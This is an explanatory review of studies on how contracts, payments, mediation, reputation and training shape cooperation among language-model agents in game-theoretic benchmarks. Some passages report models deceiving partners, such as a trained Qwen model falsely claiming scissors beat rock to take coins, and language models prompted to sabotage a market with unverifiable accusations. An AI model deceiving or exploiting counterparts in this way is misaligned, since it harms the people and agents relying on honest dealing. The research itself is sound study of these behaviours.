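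The prediction of no change assumes that the player cares only about the penalties. The interrogation story and the persona stay the same when the numbers grow, so a model that also responds to those could reasonably change its behaviour. But the simplest version of this account predicts that a fixed liking for cooperation would have less influence as the stakes rise, and Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more. Han and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including the way models represent small decimals, differences in how companies train their models, and a distorted version of human reactions to stakes. Their experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

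Tewolde and colleagues found that models respond to points when told to maximise them. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed models in repeated games with an explicit moral context, and found that they often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so lowered their payoff. But a designer who sets a fine needs the model to weigh it in the right proportion to everything else. Han and colleagues rescaled whole games and didn't test added payments, so their results don't show how models would respond to a fine. The results are still a reason to test a contract in the units that agents will use, because a fine of 1.5 dollars may not have the same effect as one of 150 cents.

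### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Instead of points, one could offer a model something it seems to want. Earlier studies found that models choose consistently between outcomes and have some preferences their developers never intended. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the outcomes models prefer also work as rewards.

Zhou and Ackerman first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities, saving different animals or adopting different policies. They fitted a utility ranking for each model from these choices. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking, so the preferences were at least consistent.

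Then the models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompts came in 8,400 matched pairs, and the two prompts in a pair differed only in what a sponsor would fund if the piece won a competition. One offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the offers.

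Zhou and Ackerman also made three comparisons with other cues, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Prompt tested | Prompt it competed against | How often the tested prompt won (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Offers an outcome the model ranks highly | Offers an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% (48.7 to 53.6) |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't | 76.8% (71.8 to 81.8) |
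| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1 to 65.7) |
| Offers a harmful outcome | Offers no outcome | 40.5% (35.7 to 45.3) |

Offering a model an outcome it preferred made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas urging it to do its best helped in 25. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger effects, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives worked no better than offering nothing. Letting the models reason before writing an essay didn't help either. The improvement from simply urging them to do their best shows that they could have written better.

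The harmful offers lowered quality, so models do take the sentence about consequences into account. But they may have doubted that a sponsor existed, or that a slightly better essay would help much against unknown rivals. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the latest frontier models because of cost.

How much this counts against payments depends on what they are for. A contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma attaches a number to each of two actions, and the model only has to pick one. These models chose consistently between stated outcomes in the first part of the experiment. Paying for careful work is different because the prospect of a reward has to make the agent sustain its effort over a long piece of text. When the experiment tested this kind of payment, a sentence of encouragement had more effect than any reward offered.

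### Paying by contribution

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has language models negotiate transfers in words. Before acting, each agent considers whether its planned action would help or harm the others. It asks for a payment if the action would help them and offers one if it would harm them. After the task, the agents divide the reward according to what each contributed.

The standard for that division is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. Imagine the agents joining the group one at a time, and note how much the total reward rises when agent i joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that rise over every possible order:

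φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (N − |C| − 1)! / N! ] · [ R(C ∪ {i}) − R(C) ],

where the sum covers every group C that doesn't include agent i, N is the number of agents and R(C) is what a group earns.

In the two-player Escape Room, the agents can earn 9 together, but neither can gain anything alone. The second agent to join therefore adds 9, and each agent is second in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5. The agent that leaves through the door pays 5.5 of its 10 to the one that gave up 1 to pull the lever. Both then end up with 4.5, so they have no reason to argue over who pulls the lever.

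Hua and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V3. The agents consistently failed without negotiation and succeeded only occasionally with ordinary negotiation. Adding the reasoning about help and harm got them to cooperate, but the first agent to secure a deal could take too much. With the full procedure, the division was close to equal.

It isn't clear that the payment motivated the agents. The final division happens after the door opens, when a selfish agent holding 10 would do better to keep it. The example prompts also tell each agent that it needs to ask for or pay reward according to its Shapley value. An agent that hands over 5.5 may just be following that instruction, much as agents given an altruistic persona followed theirs in Phelps and Russell's experiments.

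In a longer game, Raid Battle, four agents had ten turns to defeat a boss. Attacking earned an agent 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the boss's attacks to protect teammates earned only 0.5. On the easiest level, agents with ordinary negotiation drew the boss's attacks once, while those with the full procedure did so 17 times.

Hua and colleagues also compared the shares that agents agreed on with the shares they should have received. The table below gives the average errors in percentage points, calculated from their figures. The first column shows what the error would have been if each agent had taken a quarter share.

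| Level | Equal quarters | Reasoning about help and harm only | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The full procedure was the most accurate at every level, but the correct shares were all between 22% and 30%. An equal split would have done almost as well at level 2, and at levels 2 and 3 it would have been more accurate than the agents that reasoned only about help and harm.

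Contributions are also harder to estimate than to define, because nobody observes what the group would have earned without a given member. Hua and colleagues' formula for finished games uses an agent's contribution to the whole group in place of its contribution to each smaller group. The weights in the average add up to 1, so the result equals that one contribution. In Escape Room it would be 9 for each agent, so the agents would claim 18 in total when there is only 9 to share, and they would have to bargain down to that amount.

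In a simulated software company, no game rules fixed how much each agent contributed, and the agents argued for their own roles. Hua and colleagues compared the shares the agents agreed on with a range based on each role's code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. On one of the two projects, the chief technology officer received 25% for work worth 5% to 12%, while the programmer received 25% for work worth at least 31%. Most other shares fell within or near their range.

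### Fine-tuning on payoffs

Once a language model is trained on its payoffs, it behaves much like other reinforcement-learning agents. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in games against themselves. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which they disguised by calling the actions A and B. Every model cooperated some of the time at first, then drifted towards constant defection. All the families also ended up playing greedily in two bargaining games.

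In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors card, and the player with the winning card values a coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, and then each states how many coins it wants. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per player. If they give every coin to the player who values it more, the average is 50. After training on their own payoffs, the models told each other honestly which card they held but still asked for all the coins.

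Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards. Apart from scale, this is the same as reward sharing in which each agent keeps half its reward. These agents cooperated almost perfectly with each other, without any contract or payment in the prompt, but they had trouble when paired with agents trained on their own payoffs.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's average reward | Partner's average reward |
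|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoffs | Own payoffs | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Own payoffs | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own payoffs | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents shared reward only during training. Afterwards they kept giving coins away, but greedy strangers sent no reward back.

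The last two rows come from a training method that rewards reciprocity. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than comparable play. Where ordinary training would reinforce agent 1's action at time t according to its own advantage A¹ₜ, Advantage Alignment uses

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A¹ₖ,

where A² is the other agent's advantage, γ discounts events further apart and β sets the strength of the added term. If agent 1 has been doing well lately, the sum is positive, and training favours actions that also help agent 2. If it has been doing badly, training favours actions that hurt agent 2. The resulting agents cooperated with one another, retaliated against greedy partners and forgave them when they improved. With β at 0, every run ended in greed.

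The method isn't yet dependable. In Trust-and-Split, two of eight training runs with Qwen still ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, ended with the model producing malformed text. Training also requires the other agent's rewards, which competing companies are unlikely to share. The finished agent can play without them.

A trainer can also add reward that comes from nobody. Tennant and colleagues did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), where they fine-tuned models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with explicit moral rewards based on either actions or consequences. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), which builds on their work, writes the reward as

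R = R_env + α · R_action,

the payoff from the game plus a weighted judgement of the action. Like LIO's nearly free incentives, the moral term costs the other player nothing, so it is a subsidy rather than a transfer.

Papers disagree on whether such training carries over to new situations. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that Tennant and colleagues' test games were too similar to the training games to show that it does. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated environments, but only when the games were repeated public goods games. The choice of game therefore seems to matter as much as the reward.

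Training can change how a model responds to payoffs without using a reward signal. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o to imitate the choices that either a self-interested player or a morally motivated one would make in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. In this sense, a developer can choose how strongly a model responds to a payment.

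### What a prompt can and can't fix

Misreading and bad arithmetic are the easiest failures to fix. An experimenter can list the payoffs after the fine, so the model doesn't have to subtract it, and can give the model a calculator, as Hua and colleagues did for contributions. The experimenter can also specify in the prompt who collects the fine, though this helps only if the model treats that statement as true.

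A prompt can supply a whole strategy if the game is simple enough. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The model largely did so in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the same kind of instruction didn't produce robust cooperation in the two bargaining games. Copying a partner's last move is much harder when the model first has to decide whether an offer was greedy or a message was a lie than when the move is just A or B.

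A fixed prompt also can't adapt to an opponent that trains against it. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. In one exchange, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered the arithmetic of the offer but not the possibility that its partner was deceiving it. The same training against an Advantage Alignment agent led the small model to cooperate instead.

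### From points to a principal's money

CoopEval gives models a motive by telling them to maximise points, so its results mainly show whether models understand a mechanism and respond to it. The results apply best to an agent whose principal has a single goal measured in the same unit as the payments, such as a purchasing agent told to minimise total cost, including any fines.

Most principals want several things: a company may want a supplier that is cheap, delivers quickly and will still deal with it next year. Unless the company puts a price on speed and goodwill, its agent has to guess how much of either is worth a $1,000 fine. A contract that would make cooperation the dominant strategy for the company may then not make it dominant for the agent.

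An agent can also give away too much of its principal's money. A selfish player would refuse a contract that left it with 0.8 when it could get 1 without one, but an agreeable agent might sign because its principal bears the 0.2 loss. The veto protects the principal only if the agent treats the principal's losses as a reason to refuse.

Principals can respond to such losses by rewriting the prompt, switching to another model or fine-tuning on the money the agent makes. Payments would then shape behaviour much as reward does in reinforcement learning, though slowly, and only where the principal can see which decisions were costly. The same process could remove whatever generosity the model started with, as it did when Piche and colleagues trained models on their own payoffs. Contracts would have to be in force while principals make these changes, because an agent selected without them learns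 to succeed in a market where defecting is profitable.

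## Which mechanism works best when the same language models try each one?

For their benchmark CoopEval, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Tewolde and colleagues had the same language models play the same games under several mechanisms. This allows a more direct comparison than separate studies do. Besides contracts and reputation, CoopEval covers two mechanisms that don't involve payments: repetition, where the same players keep meeting, and mediation, where players can let a third party choose their actions.

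The experiments covered six configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, the cheapest model in the group. The models played in every possible combination three times, except in the reputation experiments, where partners changed every round. In total, they made over 50,000 decisions.

The prompts left out the names of the games and gave the actions neutral labels, so that models would have to reason about their choices. This didn't always disguise the game. In a sample response, Gemini identifies "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs.

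### Four dilemmas on one scale

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the running example, and the other three games vary the number of players, actions and roles.

| Game | What players choose | Each gets if all defect | Each gets if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate or defect | 1 | 2 |
| Public goods, three players | Keep 1 point, or add it to a pot that grows by half before all three share it | 1 | 1.5 |
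| Traveler's Dilemma | A price from 2 to 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Trust | One player decides whether to invest, the other whether to share the returns | 4 | 10 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers who name the same price each earn that price. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. When both ask for 5, either can earn 6 by dropping to 4. The same reasoning applies at 4 and at 3, so selfish sellers end up at 2.

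In Trust, the first player has already invested 1 point with the second and can invest another 4. The second player's business multiplies the total investment by four, and the second player then either splits the result equally or keeps it all. If the first player invests everything and the second keeps it all, the first ends up with 0 points and the second with 20.

To average across games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates. An average payoff of 1.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes 0.5.

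### How the models used each mechanism

In the repeated games, each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, and the models saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. The researchers ran 15 rounds and weighted each payoff by the chance that the game would have lasted that long, instead of ending games at random.

Reputation used the same continuation probability, but models met new partners each round. In Reputation−, they saw their partner's recent games. Reputation+ also showed the earlier games of that partner's opponents, of those opponents' opponents, and so on.

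A mediator in CoopEval is a published plan. It counts how many players have delegated to it, then plays the same action for all of them. Suppose a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. A player's own payoffs are then:

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates independently | Other defects independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
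| **Cooperate independently** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect independently** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better than both if the other player also delegates. This depends on the mediator cooperating only when both players delegate. If it also cooperated for a lone delegator, the other player could defect and earn 3.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. For a contract, each model proposed a whole number of points for every action. A player who took that action would receive that many points from the others or, if the number was negative, give that many to them. For example, a contract with −2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating fines a defector 2 points. Each model then approved as many proposals as it liked, and the proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. A contract took effect only if every player then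 signed it. The models chose a mediator by the same vote, and each player then decided whether to delegate to it.

These contracts had the same payments for every player and no signing fee, so a proposer in the Prisoner's Dilemma couldn't take the whole gain from cooperation, whereas a proposer in Christoffersen and colleagues' game could.

### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if a one-off game has an outcome that every player strictly prefers to a Nash equilibrium, the players can get that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium under contracts or mediation. The same holds under repetition or Reputation+ if the continuation probability is high enough and the players see the full history.

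In all the proofs, players aim for the better outcome and return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates. When the games are repeated, the second player in Trust needs the highest continuation probability to cooperate. This player gains 10 once by keeping everything but loses 6 in each later round, so cooperating is better for them only if the probability is above 0.625. The experiments use 0.8, well above this threshold.

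However, the models saw only three rounds of history. With shortened histories, the proof establishes only a Nash equilibrium, which may rely on threats that a selfish player wouldn't carry out. The same is true of Reputation− even with full histories, because it doesn't provide enough information to apply a rule used in the proof for Reputation+, which excuses players for defecting against a partner in bad standing.

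Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. If everyone else plans to defect and reject any contract, a player gains nothing by being willing to sign. In the mediation example, a player who delegates alone gets 1, the same as for defecting. Christoffersen and colleagues' stronger theorem rules out bad equilibria, but it assumes a single proposer instead of a vote. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect one of CoopEval's mechanisms to work better than another.

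### The scores

In practice, the mechanisms differed greatly. The scores for individual games below are calculated from the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
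| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated often. It chose the cooperative action about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

Contracts have the highest mean, but almost all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. Without it, contracts would average 0.78 and mediation 0.77. Repetition did better than both in the Trust game. The results support using contracts or mediation rather than these forms of reputation, but they don't show that contracts generally work better than mediation.

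Mediation may have done poorly in the public goods game because one uncooperative player can undo it. If one of the three players doesn't delegate, a mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates will defect for the other two, which loses the whole gain. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. If all three sign a contract and one defects anyway, the other two can still contribute, which preserves two thirds of the gain.

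The mediator designs were also worse in this game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Trust, delegating was a Nash equilibrium under 80 to 89% of the designs that models proposed. The rate was about 22% lower in public goods and the Traveler's Dilemma, mainly because GPT-4o's designs often failed in both games. GPT-5.2's designs also often failed in public goods, and Qwen's in the Traveler's Dilemma.

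### What happens when higher earners spread?

Owners are likely to copy agents that earn more and drop those that earn less. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which strategies that earn more become more common. The six models began with equal shares of a population. At each of 1,000 steps, model i's share xᵢ changed to

xᵢ · exp(0.1 fᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ · exp(0.1 fⱼ),

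where fᵢ is the model's average payoff against the current population. The denominator keeps the shares adding up to 1. If one model earns 1 point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10.5% per step.

| Mechanism | Mean score with equal shares | Mean score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
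| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma always earns 1 more than a cooperator facing the same partner, so selection removed GPT-4o. With a mechanism, defectors earn less as the partners they can exploit disappear. In one public goods simulation with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end.

Reputation isn't in the table because the simulation requires a separate payoff for each model against each possible partner. Under reputation, models faced a changing mix of partners, so they had no such payoffs.

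Contracts, mediation and repetition score about the same after selection, so the differences in the original scores depend heavily on how well each mechanism works with weak players. No model learned during the simulation. The average rose because models that cooperated successfully took over the population. GPT-4o would still have scored only 0.25 under mediation against the models that remained.

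The simulation can also turn small differences into large ones. If one model kept a lead of 0.05 points over another, its share would grow about 148 times as much over 1,000 steps. Each pairing had only three repeats, so luck may have affected which models survived. No new models could enter, so the simulation can't show whether cooperation would withstand a model trained to exploit the mechanism.

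### Why some models score above 1 with contracts

A score above 1 means that a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Suppose a contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma fines defectors 3, and one player defects anyway. The cooperator receives the fine and ends up with 3, while the defector ends up with 0. Their scores are 2 and −1, which average 0.5, the same as without the fine.

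| Model | Mediation | Contracts | Contracts, public goods only | Contracts, other three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 0.853 | 1.138 | 1.28 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 0.868 | 1.055 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.760 | 0.831 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.583 | 0.778 | 1.55 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.863 | 0.557 | −0.31 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.243 | 0.450 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

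Claude's low score of 0.557 with contracts was mainly due to the public goods game, where it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. In the other three games, it did about as well with contracts as it did with mediation overall. Tewolde and colleagues explain that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts while GPT-4o and Qwen occasionally defected. After selection made those two models rarer, Claude's overall score rose to 0.798.

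A few contracts with large rewards may have had a large effect on this result. One contract in the paper's sample prompts gives 18 points for cooperating, in a set of games where the highest ordinary payoff is 20 and most are far smaller. The reported error on Claude's public goods payoff is 0.62 points, more than the 0.5-point difference between everyone defecting and everyone cooperating. The error on the average for all six models is only 0.003, as one would expect if the other players gained what Claude lost.

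Individual models' scores under contracts therefore reflect the payments between them as well as how much they cooperated. Three repeats are too few to show that Claude generally handles contracts badly. If it does, its principal would bear the loss even though the group's average still looked good.

### Are contracts simply easier to understand?

Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. A contract states how much an agent will gain or lose for each action. With reputation, an agent has to read a history, use it to predict the partner's behaviour and decide how to respond.

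This fits the main results, but the Stag Hunt results count against it. In CoopEval's version, each player earned 5 when both hunted. The models averaged 4.96 under Reputation− and 4.89 under Reputation+, but only 4.33 with contracts, the lowest of any mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen each averaged 3.53 with contracts, close to the 3.25 and 3.56 they earned without a mechanism. A record may be enough to reassure a player that its partner will hunt, whereas a contract adds several decisions that a weaker model can get wrong.

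Difficulty reading histories also can't explain all of reputation's poor results. Models had to read histories under repetition too, and they scored much higher there. Under reputation, in the first round of public goods and the Traveler's Dilemma, before there was any history, all the models except Gemini free-rode or undercut their partners 50 to 100% of the time.

The effect of extra information is less clear than it looks from the averages. Reputation+ scored lower than Reputation−, possibly because the longer histories were confusing, but nearly two thirds of the gap comes from the Trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also ran the Prisoner's Dilemma with five combinations of history length and continuation probability, and players earned an average of 1.436 under Reputation− and 1.437 under Reputation+.

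Long histories make some models cooperate less. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when shown one past round, but only 25% when shown 80. Other models in the same test, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B, stayed at or near 100%. With three rounds, the length CoopEval used, GPT-OSS-20B still cooperated 95% of the time. But the nested histories in Reputation+ contain much more text than three rounds of a two-player game, so they could still reduce cooperation.

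When CoopEval's models could see their partners' histories, they defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Under Reputation−, average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 1.54 to 1.41 and then 1.32 as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.8 and then 0.9. Selfish players should have cooperated more as that probability rose, because a good record is worth more in a longer game.

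One possible reason is that the models had no shared norm for judging one another. They couldn't know whether later partners would reward cooperation or accept a defection as punishment. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58% of the reasoning under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. But Tewolde and colleagues didn't test a version with a stated norm, so they can't tell whether one would have helped.

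The vote also gave contracts and mediation an advantage, because one good design can serve the whole group, whereas under reputation each model has to work out its own way of judging others. A more even comparison would let models propose and vote on a norm for judging others, or gossip about one another's conduct. Tewolde points out that CoopEval tests only one or two versions of each mechanism, and that other versions could change the ranking.

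It is also unclear whether the models' written reasoning shows why they cooperated. GPT-5.2 labelled that reasoning with any of 15 justifications that applied. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and finding a strategic equilibrium, which suggests that models cooperated for selfish reasons. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) warns that such reasoning is sometimes an unreliable guide to how a model decides. It recommends experiments in which different motives would lead to different actions. For example, an experiment could change the continuation probability, which should affect a selfish player but not one who always cooperates.

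### Do the findings hold for newer models?

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, repeated the one-off Prisoner's Dilemma with nine models, including newer ones than those in CoopEval, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6. Without a mechanism, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Models don't always defect when defecting would earn them more. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. With some of the scripted partners, any contribution was a waste of money, but every model still contributed something. Two models kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

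Kundu and colleagues also tested a mechanism that tells players how similar their decisions tend to be. Suppose a player in the running example expects its partner to make the same choice with probability p and otherwise defect. Cooperating earns 2p on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating looks better when p is above 1/2. This comparison treats the player's choice as evidence about the partner's. If the partner's choice is already fixed, defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating.

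Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and never at 100%.

Kundu and colleagues rank similarity signals among the top three mechanisms they compared, but the signal needn't be informative to work. The Gemini and Claude models also responded to scores based on random noise. A partner that ignores a meaningless score can easily exploit an agent that cooperates because of it.

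### Do they hold in a market?

CoopEval's games are small, with payoffs that fit in a short prompt. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared mechanisms in a simulated market with 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so it had to trade. A trading partner could take the goods and deliver nothing.

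The market ran for 200 rounds. Starting in round 51, Ng and Shen added agents programmed to always defect, and there were 16 by the end. The table shows the average honest agent's total utility under five of the eight conditions.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, before the defectors | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
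| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |

Mediation again did well, but contracts and reputation did worse than communication alone. Agents made 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 without any added mechanism. They rejected about 15% of contracts and let another 15% expire. Of the contracts that came due, they broke 21%, even though the penalty of 6 was twice the value of a traded unit.

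The two studies start from different baselines. In CoopEval, models without a mechanism played once and nearly always defected, so a contract could improve almost every game. Ng and Shen's agents met repeatedly, could talk to each other and saw their partners' past behaviour in every condition. Many would have traded honestly without a contract, so for them it mostly added work. CoopEval's models also needed only one contract for a whole game, while Ng and Shen's agents had to propose, review and sign a new one for each deal.

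Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the gap of 79 between contracts and communication alone could be due to chance. When they replaced the programmed defectors with language models told to sabotage the market, their first prompt unexpectedly raised the total under mediation from 1,556 to 1,773. Later prompts were more effective. The most damaging one told saboteurs to mix real trades with accusations that nobody could check, and to flood honest agents with tempting offers. It reduced the total to 1,350, which was still higher than communication alone achieved against the programmed defectors.

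Contracts have worked better in another setting with more complicated interactions. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents moved around a board and bargained over the resources they needed to reach their goals. Across a range of models, agents did better with contracts than with ordinary trading, especially when the contracts were written as programs.

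## Can language models write good contracts and keep them?

CoopEval's contracts are lists of numbers that set how many points a program deducts for each action. A contract in ordinary language can cover much more. A caterer might promise two pizzas a week, but reserve the right to replace a pizza with two pasta dishes when ingredients run short and agree to make up any missing meals the week after. Terms that depend on what happens are called contingencies. The caterer might also promise to use fresh ingredients where possible, an open-ended duty that saves both sides from listing every case in advance.

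This flexibility has drawbacks. If the contract doesn't cover spoiled tomatoes, the parties only find out what they owe each other after the tomatoes spoil. "Where possible" is ambiguous, and each side will be tempted to read it in its own favour. The parties themselves, a court or another language model must interpret the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues' formal contracts can avoid these problems only by covering every case in advance, which is impractical for a complicated task.

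Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, make this precise by treating a contract as a test C that a whole course of events τ either passes or fails. C(τ) is 1 if both parties did everything they owed and 0 otherwise. A pair of strategies complies with the contract if

P(C(τ) = 1) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the tolerated chance of failure, which they set at 5%. Contingencies make the test depend on earlier events. A contract is incomplete if it permits several courses of action without choosing between them, or if situations can arise in which no action passes the test.

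### Early tests

The first experiments used much simpler contracts. *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, Christoffersen et al., 2023) extended formal contracts to Minecraft, but these contracts could still only adjust the players' rewards.

In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 agents a fixed contract for each game and let them choose the size of the payment. In a public goods game, for example, anyone who didn't invest $100 had to pay the others an amount the proposer set. With contracts, the agents' total reward tripled in the Prisoner's Dilemma, rose by 40% in the public goods game, and rose by a third in Harvest, where the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13. These figures come from only five or ten runs per game.

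Yan and colleagues then let the agents in Harvest choose whom to contract with and how long a contract would last. The agents did worse the more they had to decide, though the researchers had expected this freedom to help. Choosing one number in a good contract was evidently easier for these models than designing the contract.

### A board game with promises

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, published in July 2026, has models do more of the drafting. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, is a game for two players, Red and Blue, who start in the same corner of a 4-by-4 board and try to reach the opposite one. Moving onto a square uses up one chip of that square's colour. Seven squares are red, seven are blue, and the start and goal are green. Each player begins with 14 chips of their own colour and 2 green ones.

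A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player who doesn't scores 0. The shortest route takes six steps and leaves 10 of a player's 16 chips, so each player can score 70 and the pair can score 140. If one player supplies the chip for the other's step, the first loses 5 points and the second gains 5, so the total doesn't change.

The benchmark has 80 boards of three kinds. On the 20 independent boards, both players can reach the goal with their own chips. On the 20 mutually dependent boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. On the 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone, but Blue needs at least one red chip.

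In the main version of the game, players can make non-binding promises to pay for each other's steps. When the partner reaches the square, the player who promised decides again whether to pay. A player who has already received all the help it needs can save 5 points by refusing. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it arises whenever one side has to help first and benefit later.

Each of six models played against a copy of itself. The prompt told them to be selfish and to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit. It also listed each player's best route and the chips that player would need, so the game tests bargaining more than route-finding.

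### One agreement in three forms

Before the first move, the players have up to eight turns to negotiate a contract. On one mutually dependent board, two copies of GPT-4.1 agreed that Blue would pay for three of Red's steps onto blue squares. In return, Red would pay for two of Blue's steps onto red squares and for Blue's final step onto the green goal.

They made several mistakes on the way. Red first offered a red chip for a blue square. Blue claimed it could finish alone, which is impossible on such a board, and Red accepted this. Blue then asked for a red chip for the green goal before noticing the error. If their final reading of the board is correct, each player pays for six steps in total and scores 70, the best joint result.

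CT-Bench can turn an agreement into a binding contract in three ways. In the compiled form, a judge model, Qwen3-235B, summarises the conversation as structured data that lists who pays for each square and in which colour. Both players see this summary and have to accept it. When Red steps onto the first blue square, the program takes a chip from Blue, which can't refuse. A player who has no chip to pay with scores 0 immediately.

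In the natural-language form, the judge rereads the whole negotiation rather than a summary at every move, and decides whether the agreement covers that move. In this example, the judge would have to ignore the mistaken offers, including Red's early request for a blue chip on a square that isn't part of the final deal.

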